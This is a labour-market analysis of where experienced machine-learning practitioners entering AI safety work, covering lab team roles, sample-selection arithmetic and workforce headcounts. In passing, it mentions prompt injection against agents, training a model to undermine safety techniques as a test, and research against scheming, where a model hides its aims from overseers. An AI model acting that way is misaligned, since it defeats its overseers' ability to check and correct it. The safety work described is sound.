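# Do experienced machine-learning practitioners who take up AI safety go mainly to frontier labs?

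## The claim and the people it concerns

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Few people work in it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Some work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest work for outside organisations, which include nonprofits, government institutes, university groups and small companies.

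Organisations outside the frontier labs report that they need senior technical people and seldom get them. The hiring managers interviewed for BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* most wanted people who could own a project and lead it unaided. MATS, which runs a large fellowship (a fixed-term programme, usually about three months long, that trains people for safety work under a mentor), heard much the same in 23 interviews in late 2025. Its interviewees had too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors who come out of such programmes. Labs, meanwhile, have been hiring fast. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said one Anthropic safety team was tripling in size each year, while FAR AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. The obvious guess is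 that the senior people these organisations lack are working at the labs.

The complaint is vaguer than it first looks, though. Kidd said that organisations have the money and the need to hire but that candidates fall below their bar, which doesn't establish who applies. MATS also interviewed people at labs, so the shortage of supervisors may not be peculiar to nonprofits. And Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, did not list senior machine-learning engineers among the hardest people to find, who were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field.

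### What lab safety teams do

A lab safety team is a group inside a frontier lab that works mainly on alignment, interpretability, safeguards or testing for dangerous capabilities. Job advertisements are the plainest public account of that work, though employers write them to attract people.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The daily work is mostly experiments on language models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists sample projects that include training a model to undermine the lab's safety techniques, to test how well they hold up. Another is running reinforcement-learning experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. The same team also assesses new models before release. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, the counterpart team there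 publishes research and puts promising methods into the models the company deploys.

Interpretability is research on what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Much of the work is engineering. Researchers train secondary models that break a large model's internal activity into simpler components, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* compares this to training a language model, with jobs running stably across thousands of chips. Engineers on the team also maintain a system for running models that lets a researcher change the internal activity midway through a computation and see the effect on the output. Anthropic describes engineering as the team's bottleneck, and the company now applies the team's results in safety audits that have deadlines.

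Safeguards are classifiers, monitoring and other measures that prevent or detect misuse of a deployed model. The duties in Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) include generating synthetic data to train classifiers and detecting attacks spread over many exchanges, in which no single message looks alarming. Staff also defend AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. This is production work. In a recruiting post, Anthropic described classifiers that run over live conversations with one of its Claude Opus models.

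Capability testing measures whether a model could carry out something catastrophic or help someone else do so. A 2025 advertisement from Anthropic lists biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomous replication among the subjects, and the results help determine when a model needs stronger security. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* places the team that does this testing, the Frontier Red Team, in the company's Policy organisation, so anyone who counted only research departments would miss it. OpenAI's Preparedness team combines this kind of testing with building mitigations, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. The team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* also crosses categories, measuring how agents behave and turning their real-world failures into training material.

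MATS found that labs separate safety research from production roles. This division cuts across all these teams and matters more for the question of experience. Researchers try out ideas, and production engineers make them work in a product, where they have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Production roles require senior engineering skill, and labs fill them largely from their existing engineers. An engineer with ten years of experience may therefore move into safety work without applying outside the company.

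### How outside organisations differ

The nonprofits that BlueDot interviewed were part of a group of small employers, each with fewer than fifty staff, that cannot match the salaries at big technology companies. Kidd added that nonprofits have no equity to offer, although a few well-funded ones pay well. A senior hire at one of these small employers often has to set the research agenda and manage people as well as do the research.

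University groups offer more freedom over topics but usually less access to the newest models. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, said that many researchers feel they must go into industry to work on state-of-the-art systems. That feeling is somewhat exaggerated, since some company employees report little more access than academics have. Government institutes study and test AI for a state. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) notes that some policy posts in public institutions require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, which would exclude many candidates regardless of experience. Small companies are harder to classify because they can offer equity, as labs do, but do not train frontier models.

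### Who counts as experienced

An experienced practitioner here is someone with several years of professional machine-learning research or engineering. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covered 69 open roles at eight safety organisations in June 2026 and found that only 11 stated a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four.

Experience requirements vary between labs and between roles at the same lab. For its interpretability role, Anthropic asks for five to ten or more years of building software but does not require research experience. For safeguards, it asks for at least four years in machine-learning engineering or applied research, and time in academia counts. For alignment, it asks for "significant" engineering experience and some familiarity with safety research, but requires no formal credentials. In a 2025 advertisement for an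 alignment role, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, OpenAI asked for a doctorate or equivalent research experience, and strong engineering skills on large machine-learning systems.

A source that records one of a candidate's qualifications tells us little about the others. An engineer who has spent ten years on distributed systems at a cloud company, and has never trained a model, meets the years-of-experience part of Anthropic's interpretability standard but would fail any test that required a doctorate or safety papers. A new graduate with a machine-learning doctorate could meet the safeguards requirement in their first job. Someone who has spent only two years training large models at a lab has skills that almost nobody outside can acquire. A 26-year-old who finished a fellowship and then published two years of alignment experiments may know more about safety research than the other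 three combined, yet look junior on every conventional measure.

Sources report age and degrees most readily, but these are poor substitutes for experience. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median MATS fellow is 27, that about 15% already hold doctorates and that 20% have no bachelor's degree. These figures don't show how long fellows have worked in machine learning. Kidd also argued that young people can have an edge because the newest AI tools have existed for such a short time, which makes years worked a weaker guide than in an older trade.

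The definition of "experienced" can determine the answer. BlueDot notes that relatively few people have five or more years of direct safety experience. By that definition, experienced people are scarce everywhere, including at labs, because the field is young. The potential pool is far larger if years of machine learning count instead. BlueDot's interviewees would accept a strong record from outside the field, whether it consisted of years of work or a few impressive projects.

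Labs and nonprofits may also mean different things by "senior". In an earlier round of 31 interviews, published in 2024 as *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS found that labs wanted experienced empirical researchers who could clear a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten full-time-equivalent staff wanted similar researchers with some experience, while those with ten to thirty also gave priority to communicators and managers. An excellent engineer who goes to Anthropic is a loss to a nonprofit that needed an engineer, but less clearly a loss to one that needed a research manager.

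### Three statements inside one claim

According to the diversion explanation, organisations outside the labs see few experienced applicants because such people go to the labs. This explanation combines three statements, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

1. Most experienced practitioners who take up safety work join frontier labs.
2. Their choice explains much of the scarcity that nonprofits report.
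3. Published figures hide this, because they omit lab staff or undercount them.

Whether experienced practitioners who take up AI safety go mainly to frontier labs depends on who is counted. The labs' share rises if the count includes every engineer who transfers internally to a safeguards team, and it probably falls if the count is limited to people who left another employer to do safety research.

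The second statement needs a counterfactual. Suppose 100 experienced people enter the field in a year and 80 join labs. If none of the 80 would have considered a nonprofit, nonprofits would have had the same 20 candidates even if the labs had hired nobody, and diversion explains none of their shortage. If half of the 80 would have applied to nonprofits, there would have been 60 candidates, and diversion explains much of the shortage. The first statement is true in both cases, so even an accurate headcount can't show which one is real.

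The third is about record-keeping. It could be true even if most experienced entrants went to nonprofits, as long as the figures left out enough of those who went to labs.

There are good reasons to take diversion seriously. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* gives the usual case for joining a lab, which is direct work on frontier models, talented colleagues and computing power. The essay disputes that these advantages make a lab job worthwhile, but they may still persuade someone deciding where to work. Some safety work, such as the production roles MATS described, exists only at the labs. Some people in the field already assume that safety researchers are concentrated at the labs and debate how they are distributed among them. *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* raises the concern that Google DeepMind gets too few safety researchers, partly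 because Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place to work.

### Two rival explanations

The small-pool explanation is that few experienced practitioners seek safety work anywhere. Fellowships are the main way in, and *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that they suit beginners rather than established professionals, who have to leave a job, take a large pay cut and spend three months on a programme that doesn't guarantee a post. One commenter replied that this friction has some value because it selects for commitment. Many capable people may be deterred before they ever compare a lab with a nonprofit.

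It is still hard to judge how small the pool is. In May 2026 a former Google employee posted an appeal on LinkedIn to laid-off technology workers. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* reports that it brought 27 calls in 24 hours and 118,000 impressions in twelve days. These figures don't show whether the response was thin, because every appearance on a screen counts as an impression, including repeat views by the same person, and nobody knows how many of the readers could do machine-learning research at all.

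The rejection explanation is that experienced people do apply to outside organisations, but those organisations screen them out. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Organisations received hundreds of applications for single roles, yet some positions stayed empty for months, and interviewees said some employers would rather leave a post vacant than risk the wrong hire. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* argues that candidates with the right skills fail early because they do not know the field's arguments, books and leading figures well enough to convince a hiring manager that they understand the risks. A commenter on *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler* gave a simpler reason, which was that their organisation had more good candidates than places.

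Most of this testimony comes from people in a mix of professions, including policy, law, communications and operations. A hiring manager who doubts that a civil servant will adapt to a small research group might not doubt that an engineer who has trained large models will. The rejection explanation is therefore well supported for experienced professionals in general, but much less so for machine-learning practitioners.

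If rejection explains the shortage, organisations outside the labs should receive applications from many experienced machine-learning people but make offers to few of them. If the explanation is instead diversion to the labs or a small pool, few such people should apply in the first place. Distinguishing between those two requires data from inside the labs, which should show many experienced entrants if people are being diverted there and few if the pool is small.

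All three can still be partly true, even of one career. An engineer might delay entering the field by two years because a fellowship means giving up a salary, then apply to two nonprofits and hear nothing, then accept an offer from Anthropic. Anthropic's headcount would show only that the engineer was hired.

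## How leaving out the labs can make experienced people look scarce

An organisation outside the labs learns only about the people who apply to it. If experienced practitioners apply to labs instead, a hiring manager at a nonprofit will meet few of them, however many the field contains. Statisticians call this problem sample selection. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) describes the error that arises when whether people enter a sample depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Here the researcher wants to measure experience, and people enter the sample by deciding where to apply.

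### The arithmetic

Let E be the number of experienced people who seek safety work in a given year, and J the number of junior people. A share a of the experienced people apply only to labs, and so do a share b of the junior people. Everyone else applies to at least one outside organisation. The experienced share of the applicants that outside organisations see is then

E(1 − a) / [E(1 − a) + J(1 − b)]

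whereas the true share is E / (E + J).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 experienced and 1,800 junior people seek safety work, and that 70% of the experienced people and 10% of the junior ones apply only to labs. Organisations outside the labs would then get applications from 60 experienced people and 1,620 junior ones. Experienced people would make up 3.6% of these 1,680 applicants, compared with 10% of everyone seeking safety work.

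Labs can be very popular without distorting the share of experienced people that outside organisations see. If 70% of both groups applied only to labs, those organisations would see 60 experienced people and 540 junior ones, so the share would still be 10%. It falls only if experienced people are more likely than juniors to skip outside organisations. Swapping the two percentages in the original example raises the share to 25%, with 180 experienced people and 540 junior ones. Which group favours labs more is an empirical question. Labs need senior engineers for production roles, which suggests that experienced people do, but a famous lab presumably attracts new graduates too.

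Now suppose that nobody applies only to labs, and that just 60 experienced and 1,620 junior people seek safety work. Outside organisations still see 1,680 applicants, of whom 3.6% are experienced. The same figures can also arise if the pool of experienced people is small and some of them apply only to labs.

| Invented case | Experienced people seeking safety work | Junior people seeking safety work | Apply only to labs (experienced / junior) | Outside applicants (experienced / junior) | True experienced share | Share seen outside labs |
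|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 200 | 1,800 | 70% / 10% | 60 / 1,620 | 10% | 3.6% |
| Mixture | 120 | 1,800 | 50% / 10% | 60 / 1,620 | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Small pool | 60 | 1,620 | 0% / 0% | 60 / 1,620 | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Even with perfect records of their applicants, outside organisations could not tell which row they were in, because the records would give them only two numbers and the formula has four unknowns.

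MATS reported that the labs tend to fill production roles from their own engineers, which widens the gap further. Suppose 100 engineers moved into safety work this way in the diversion case. Including them would raise the experienced total to 300 and the true share to 14%, but outside organisations' records would stay the same.

### What a correction would need

Economists have a standard correction for sample selection bias. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats the bias as the result of leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. The analyst first estimates how likely each person was to enter the sample, then uses that estimate to add the missing variable to the main equation. Heckman applied the method to women's labour supply, where researchers could observe wages only for women who had jobs.

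The method needs some information about the people who stayed out. Winship and Mare distinguish a censored sample, which keeps those people but gives only partial information about their outcomes, from a truncated sample, which drops them. A nonprofit's applicant list is much closer to a truncated sample, since it contains nothing about an engineer who applied only to Anthropic. Winship and Mare also warn that selection models are only as good as their assumptions about how selection occurs. Anyone who tried to correct an applicant list without outside data would have to assume values for a and b, the very quantities in dispute.

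Data from the labs would help if it included people's experience. In the diversion case, 320 people apply only to labs, and 140 of them, or 44%, are experienced. If a researcher knew that these 320 people existed but not their backgrounds, they might all be junior or all be experienced, so the true experienced share could be anywhere from 3% (60 of 2,000) to 19% (380 of 2,000). A headcount of lab safety teams that omits experience would leave the same kind of uncertainty. Reporting a range instead of an estimate that rests on a guess follows the economist Charles Manski, whose approach Winship and Mare review.

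### Where candidates drop out

The later stages of hiring can be more informative than the applicant share. Winship and Mare describe a parallel in American college admissions. Studies of students already at college had found that scores on the SAT, an entrance test, barely predicted who would graduate. But those students were a filtered group, because some people who took the test never applied to college, colleges rejected others, and some of those with offers did not attend. Manski and David Wise modelled these filters and graduation together and found that the scores were a strong predictor.

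Hiring has similar filters. An experienced person may never apply, withdraw partway, be rejected or decline an offer. The three explanations differ on the stage at which experienced people are lost.

| What happens to experienced people | If diversion is the cause | If the pool is small | If rejection is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never apply to outside organisations | Common, and the same people apply to labs | Common among practitioners generally, who don't apply to lab safety teams either | Uncommon, at least at first |
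| They withdraw | Common, often for a lab job | No more than usual | Some, worn down by the process |
| The employer rejects them | No more than usual | No more than usual | Very common, even for people who could do the job |
| They decline an offer | Common, often for a lab job | No more than usual | Rare, because few receive offers |

The clearest sign that labs draw experienced people away from nonprofits would be repeated cases of such people leaving a nonprofit's hiring process, or refusing its offer, to join a lab. Published figures can easily hide this. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that is not an AI safety employer, did not separate rejected candidates from those who withdrew in its hiring data, though it noted that withdrawals were relatively few.

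A lack of experienced applicants is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that they went to labs or that there are few of them. Earlier rejections can also be the cause, since someone who gives up after a year of rejections won't be among the next year's applicants. Seven of the career-changers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had reached a point where further effort no longer felt sustainable. Other people never need to apply, for reasons that have little to do with labs. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers who can open up a new line of work are already well known and already have jobs, often at the head of their own organisations.

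Employers and applicants also act on what they expect to happen later. Winship and Mare make this point about criminal justice, where the chance that a suspect will eventually be punished may affect how keen police are to make an arrest. Similarly, a nonprofit might reject an excellent engineer because it expects a lab to poach them within a year. Its records would show a rejection, even though competition from labs was the cause. An engineer who expects nonprofits to reject them might apply only to labs, which would look like diversion even though the nonprofits' screening was the real obstacle.

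The value of *a* also depends on what employers offer. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) reports on a field experiment with public-sector jobs in Mexico. Higher pay attracted more able applicants, with no sign that it put off people drawn to public service. It also raised the share of offers accepted from 42.9% to 58%, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Those jobs are very different from machine learning, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, but the experiment shows that an employer's terms can affect both who applies and who accepts.

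Even if low pay keeps experienced people away from nonprofits, the competing employer may not be a frontier lab. The small organisations that BlueDot interviewed compared their salaries with those of big technology companies. An engineer who stays in an ordinary job at one of those companies has not entered safety work, so the small-pool explanation applies to them.

### When people apply to both

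The formula counts someone who applies to both a lab and a nonprofit among the nonprofit's applicants. Suppose all 200 experienced people in the diversion example did this, while the junior people behaved as before. Outside organisations would have 200 experienced people among their 1,820 applicants, or 11%, slightly above the true share. If 140 of the 200 then took lab jobs, nonprofits would be left with the same 60 people as in the original example. Diversion would be just as strong, but it would happen entirely through withdrawals and declined offers, so anyone who looked only at applicant statistics would conclude there was none.

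*Equilibrium Directed Search with Multiple Applications* (Albrecht, Gautier and Vroman, 2006) models a labour market in which each worker sees the advertised wages and makes a fixed number of applications, and employers compete afterwards if more than one wants the same person. When workers make more than one application each, every employer in the model advertises the low wage it would set if it had no rivals. Advertised pay is then a poor guide to how hard employers compete. The model fits labs and nonprofits only loosely, because they do not advertise the same wage, but much of their competition for staff may likewise happen after a job is advertised.

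Overlap between the applicant pools also makes rejections harder to interpret. If labs hire the strongest of the people who apply to both labs and nonprofits, the nonprofits choose from those who remain and may reject many of them for good reason. Kidd's report that hiring managers find candidates below their bar would then be accurate, and labs would have caused the problem. The formula leaves this out because it treats all experienced people as equally good.

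Counting applications instead of applicants can make experienced people look scarcer than they are if they each apply to fewer places. If each of the 60 experienced people applied to two outside organisations and each of the 1,620 junior people applied to ten, experienced people would send 120 of the 16,320 applications. That is 0.7%, about a fifth of their share of applicants.

### Scarcity in the field and scarcity at nonprofits

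Nonprofits may be right that they can't find experienced people, even if applicant figures give a wrong picture of the field. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a lasting state in which employers want more workers than are "available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and working conditions". People who would take a job at a lab but not at a nonprofit are not available to nonprofits in this sense.

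Outside organisations can be short of experienced people even when the field as a whole is not. Suppose labs and outside organisations each have 100 posts for experienced people, and 200 such people are looking, enough to fill every post. If 140 of them apply only to labs and the rest take outside posts, 40 people will find no lab job and 40 outside posts will stay empty. The outside shortage will last as long as those 40 people would rather return to ordinary technology work than join an outside organisation. If only 60 experienced people were looking, 140 of the 200 posts would stay empty whichever kind of employer those people chose.

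Recruiting more experienced people would help in either case, but if 70% of the newcomers also applied only to labs, it would take about 133 of them to fill the 40 empty posts outside the labs. Persuading the 40 applicants the labs rejected to look elsewhere would fill the same posts without recruiting anyone new.

Some people who apply only to labs would not consider a nonprofit even if the labs stopped hiring, so nonprofits are not losing them to the labs. The applicant list omits everyone who applies only to labs, so it understates the field's experience by the same amount whether or not they would consider a nonprofit.

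Employers' complaints are weak evidence of a shortage of either kind. Some posts are vacant even in a healthy labour market, and Barnow and colleagues could find no precise line between a tight market and a shortage. They looked instead at what employers did, since a real shortage should lead employers to recruit more widely, raise pay, train people or lower their minimum requirements. In case studies of four American occupations, including pharmacists and physical therapists, they found no current shortage, perhaps largely because they did the research during a severe recession.

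An organisation that stays highly selective and leaves posts open for months might be short of people, even though it doesn't look short by this test. If it has too few senior staff to supervise juniors, as MATS's interviewees did, it can't lower its requirements and train the people it hires. It could have hundreds of applicants for a post and still be unable to use most of them.

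## Counts of the safety workforce

A headcount of people already in safety jobs can include lab staff, unlike a nonprofit's applicant list. The most detailed public headcount places about one technical safety worker in seven at a frontier lab, but the lab figures are its least reliable part, and there are signs that they are much too low. If the one-in-seven share were accurate, the labs could employ most of the field's experienced people only if lab staff were far more senior than everyone else.

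### McAleese's list of organisations

Stephen McAleese published the count in September 2025 as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In 2022 he had estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count two half-time workers as one) in technical safety research and another 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. For the update he listed 70 technical organisations, with a founding year, research category and estimated number of FTEs for each. A second list covered non-technical organisations, with about 500 FTEs in total.

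The post's technical total was about 620 before a correction and 604 after it. McAleese had listed Apart Research, a small safety organisation, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a commenter asked about the two rows, he said the duplicate was an error. The corrected table has a single row of 30 FTEs. This removes 20 FTEs from the rows, but the total fell by only 16 because the earlier total was four less than the sum of its rows. Both totals exclude 25 people at three groups that had closed.

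The table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a combined 85, or 14% of either total. Including Meta's new safety group, with five, would raise the share to 15%. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no row. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, is the largest employer on the list, with 50. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has 31, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, has 29, both about twice as many as OpenAI.

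### Where the lab rows come from

In reply to questions, McAleese said that for each organisation he looked at its team page, LinkedIn, and what the organisation had produced and who was associated with it. The final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

Counting people from websites works reasonably well for a nonprofit that lists its whole staff. METR's 31 and Goodfire's 29 look like actual counts. The figures for the three labs are all multiples of five, which suggests they are estimates, and a large company's website rarely shows who works on what. When a commenter was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people, McAleese explained that he had partly worked backwards from research agendas and outputs, estimating how many people it took to do the work in a document such as Google DeepMind's safety agenda. He included teams that worked full-time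 on technical safety or interpretability, and to his knowledge each of the two companies had a few of them. He added that he could be underestimating, since both had grown quickly.

Estimating the safety workforce from published research will miss people who don't publish. An engineer may spend all year keeping a misuse classifier running over live conversations and never appear on a paper. MATS found that labs tend to fill such production roles from their existing engineers, so this method is likely to miss many of the experienced practitioners in question.

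The count also misses part-time work, and McAleese himself noted that a lab might have many employees who work on safety only some of the time. If 400 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, that would equal 40 FTEs, the same as the table's total for Anthropic.

One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40 people. If that row were changed from 30 to 40, the labs' share would still be only 15%. The share would be much larger only if the lab counts were several times too low.

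The table also gives each organisation only one category. Anthropic's is interpretability, although the company has separate teams for alignment, safeguards and capability testing. McAleese's charts of the field by research area therefore put all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability, and are not a reliable guide to what lab staff do.

### Gaps outside the labs

McAleese undercounted groups outside the labs as well as the labs themselves. His table lists 10 FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a researcher there put its real technical staff at about 18. The same researcher argued that the count covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed. The count omits academics who do similar research under another name, as well as several Chinese institutes. Each of these omissions makes the labs' share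 look larger than it is.

Another commenter tried to estimate how far McAleese's count falls short by looking at his revisions. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people worked on technical safety in 2016, and by 2025 he had raised that figure to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, the present total may also be too low, perhaps by 50% to 100%.

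That range is probably too high, because some of the revision came from a change of method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from one FTE to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had always had its current staff, so he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. Another reader, who had been around the field in 2015, thought the new figure of about 50 for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed. He also said he had covered more organisations the second time.

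The same assumption makes the growth rate unreliable. McAleese estimated that technical FTEs grow by 21% a year, but the estimate treats every organisation as having always been its present size, so the total rises only when somebody founds a new one. It therefore misses rapid hiring at existing labs, such as the Anthropic team that Kidd described as tripling each year. The labs are old compared with the other organisations on the list, so the estimate is especially uninformative about their growth.

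### Olson's estimate

Olson's column of March 2026 is the newest count, and its lab figure is far higher. The number comes second-hand from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a website that curates and rates news stories. According to that summary, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. If so, the column's comparison to a transatlantic flight covers only the safety staff of these four companies, not the whole field.

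Olson called the figure "a rough estimate". Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that the tally doesn't define "safety". The 373 might include people who do alignment research, attack their own company's models to find weaknesses, or work on trust and safety or policy, which are different jobs. Because the method is unknown, the figure can be used to show how much a different lab count would matter, but not to replace McAleese's count.

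Mentat's partial breakdown puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. That would be more than double the 70 McAleese gave for those two companies. For OpenAI, McAleese's figure is 15 and Olson's is about 200, a gap that accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between their lab totals of 85 and 373. Hiring on that scale within six months would have been noticed, so the two counts must differ mainly in whom they include, or one of them is badly wrong.

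Mentat also reports that safety staff make up 3.4% of the four companies' employees. This percentage has little bearing on where safety people work, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Hiring more salespeople lowers the percentage even if no researcher moves. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the labs' job openings, found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. For where experienced people go, the relevant comparison is between the 373 safety staff and the number at outside organisations.

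### Putting the two counts together

McAleese's first total of 620 includes 85 lab staff. Replacing that 85 with Olson's count of 373 raises the total to 908 and the labs' share from 14% to 41%.

The result illustrates how sensitive the share is and shouldn't be quoted as an estimate. The outside figures date from September 2025 and the lab figure from March 2026, so the lab figure reflects six more months of hiring. Olson's four companies include xAI, which McAleese left out. Most seriously, McAleese counted technical researchers, whereas the 373 may include people in policy or trust and safety. If it does, a fair comparison would add similar people from outside the labs. McAleese's non-technical table has 489 FTEs, 20 of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which leaves 469 to add.

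The table below varies the assumptions. The "outside" column includes five people at Meta, too few to affect the result.

| Assumption | Lab staff | Outside staff | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's first total | 85 | 535 | 14% |
| Olson's lab figure, as Mentat reports it | 373 | 535 | 41% |
| Same lab figure, Apart Research corrected | 373 | 519 | 42% |
| Corrected, and true outside staff 50% higher | 373 | 779 | 32% |
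| Corrected, and true outside staff 100% higher | 373 | 1,038 | 26% |
| Corrected, and non-technical staff added outside | 373 | 988 | 27% |

None of these combinations gives the labs half of the workforce. For a majority, the labs would need more than the 519 people counted outside them, which is about six times McAleese's figure and 40% above Olson's. The labs may employ that many, especially if every engineer on a production safeguards team counts, but no published number supports it.

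### What the labs disclose

The labs could settle much of this by reporting the size of their technical safety teams. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices, asks each company to name these teams and give the approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers on each. The question is in the company survey that appears in its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and in later editions of the index.

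The question is well designed for the purpose. It lists the kinds of research that count, including interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and methods for supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. Companies are to count each person once, under their main team, and to separate work on the immediate safety of products, such as classifiers, from longer-term research. With a full set of answers, a reader could compute the lab share under both a narrow and a broad definition of safety work.

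Hardly any company has said how large its safety team is. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, returned the survey in the July 2025 round. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had taken part by the institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025), and Meta joined for its July *AI Safety Index* (2026). The companies' answers on team size follow.

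| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not take part | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | Did not take part | No answer shown | No answer shown |
| Meta | Did not take part | Did not take part | Named teams, no number |
| xAI | Three in safety, one in product safety | No answer shown | Did not take part |
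| Z.ai | Confidential | 20–30 | 10 or more |

The most relevant companies gave no number in any of the three rounds. In December 2025, Anthropic instead listed alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and safeguards, "and more". These same groups advertise the jobs described earlier, so the company evidently regards all of them as safety research. A count of only alignment and interpretability staff would be narrower than Anthropic's own description of its work.

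OpenAI's list helps to test McAleese's row for the company. For the December edition, for which the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in early November 2025, OpenAI named seven subteams and projects under two leaders. They included interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and work against scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. If OpenAI had only 15 technical safety staff two months earlier, the seven would have averaged about two people each. Some may be projects that share staff, so the list doesn't prove the row wrong. But the list fits a team of several dozen much better than one of 15, and it doesn't depend on Olson's figure.

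xAI is the one American company that gave numbers, and they were tiny. Its four people in July 2025 are close to the two or three that Mentat reports for the following March. A year after that answer, the Future of Life Institute could find no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Whatever draws experienced practitioners to lab safety teams, then, it does not operate at every company that trains large models. If diversion is happening, it is towards three or so employers.

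Z.ai's figures show how much a count depends on which staff a company includes. In December 2025 it reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. (Post-training turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and only part of it concerns safety.) Seven months later it named a single Safety Center, working on product safety, with "10+" people. The company may not have lost anybody, because it may have stopped including post-training staff, and "10+" could also mean 25. At OpenAI or Anthropic, which have far more engineers whose work might or might not count as safety, the same ambiguity could involve hundreds of people.

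One part of the diversion claim, that published figures undercount safety staff at the labs, has fair support. The size of the undercount is unknown because the labs won't give a number.

### Publications as a cross-check

Labs don't publish headcounts, but they do publish research, and the share of it that concerns safety might serve as a rough substitute. An independent analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, the latest from 2025. One of Google's language models estimated from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, and the analyst then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, where the trend was clearest.

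If the Anthropic result reflects staffing, safety researchers were becoming a smaller share of the company. Their number could still have been rising fast, since the rest of Anthropic was also growing. The analyst suggested that the product and capabilities side may instead have begun to publish more.

The analysis also did not cover the separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. A reader listed 15 posts that had appeared only there, a large number compared with the 86 in the sample. McAleese, too, estimated lab headcounts from research output, and a count based on Anthropic's main research page would have missed the people who wrote those posts.

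Comparisons between the companies are even less reliable. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety. All three labs keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, which raises their safety shares. A commenter who made both points concluded that only private data could show what fraction of frontier work goes into safety. Each publication also counts once, so a short blog post weighs as much as a paper that took twenty people a year.

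The exercise therefore can't confirm either 85 or 373, but it gives a reason not to infer a team's size from its publications, the method that produced the lower figure.

### Seniority and new arrivals

Neither McAleese nor the Future of Life Institute recorded how experienced the people they counted were, and nothing in Mentat's account suggests that Olson did. A doctoral student counts as one FTE, as does an engineer who has trained large models for fifteen years.

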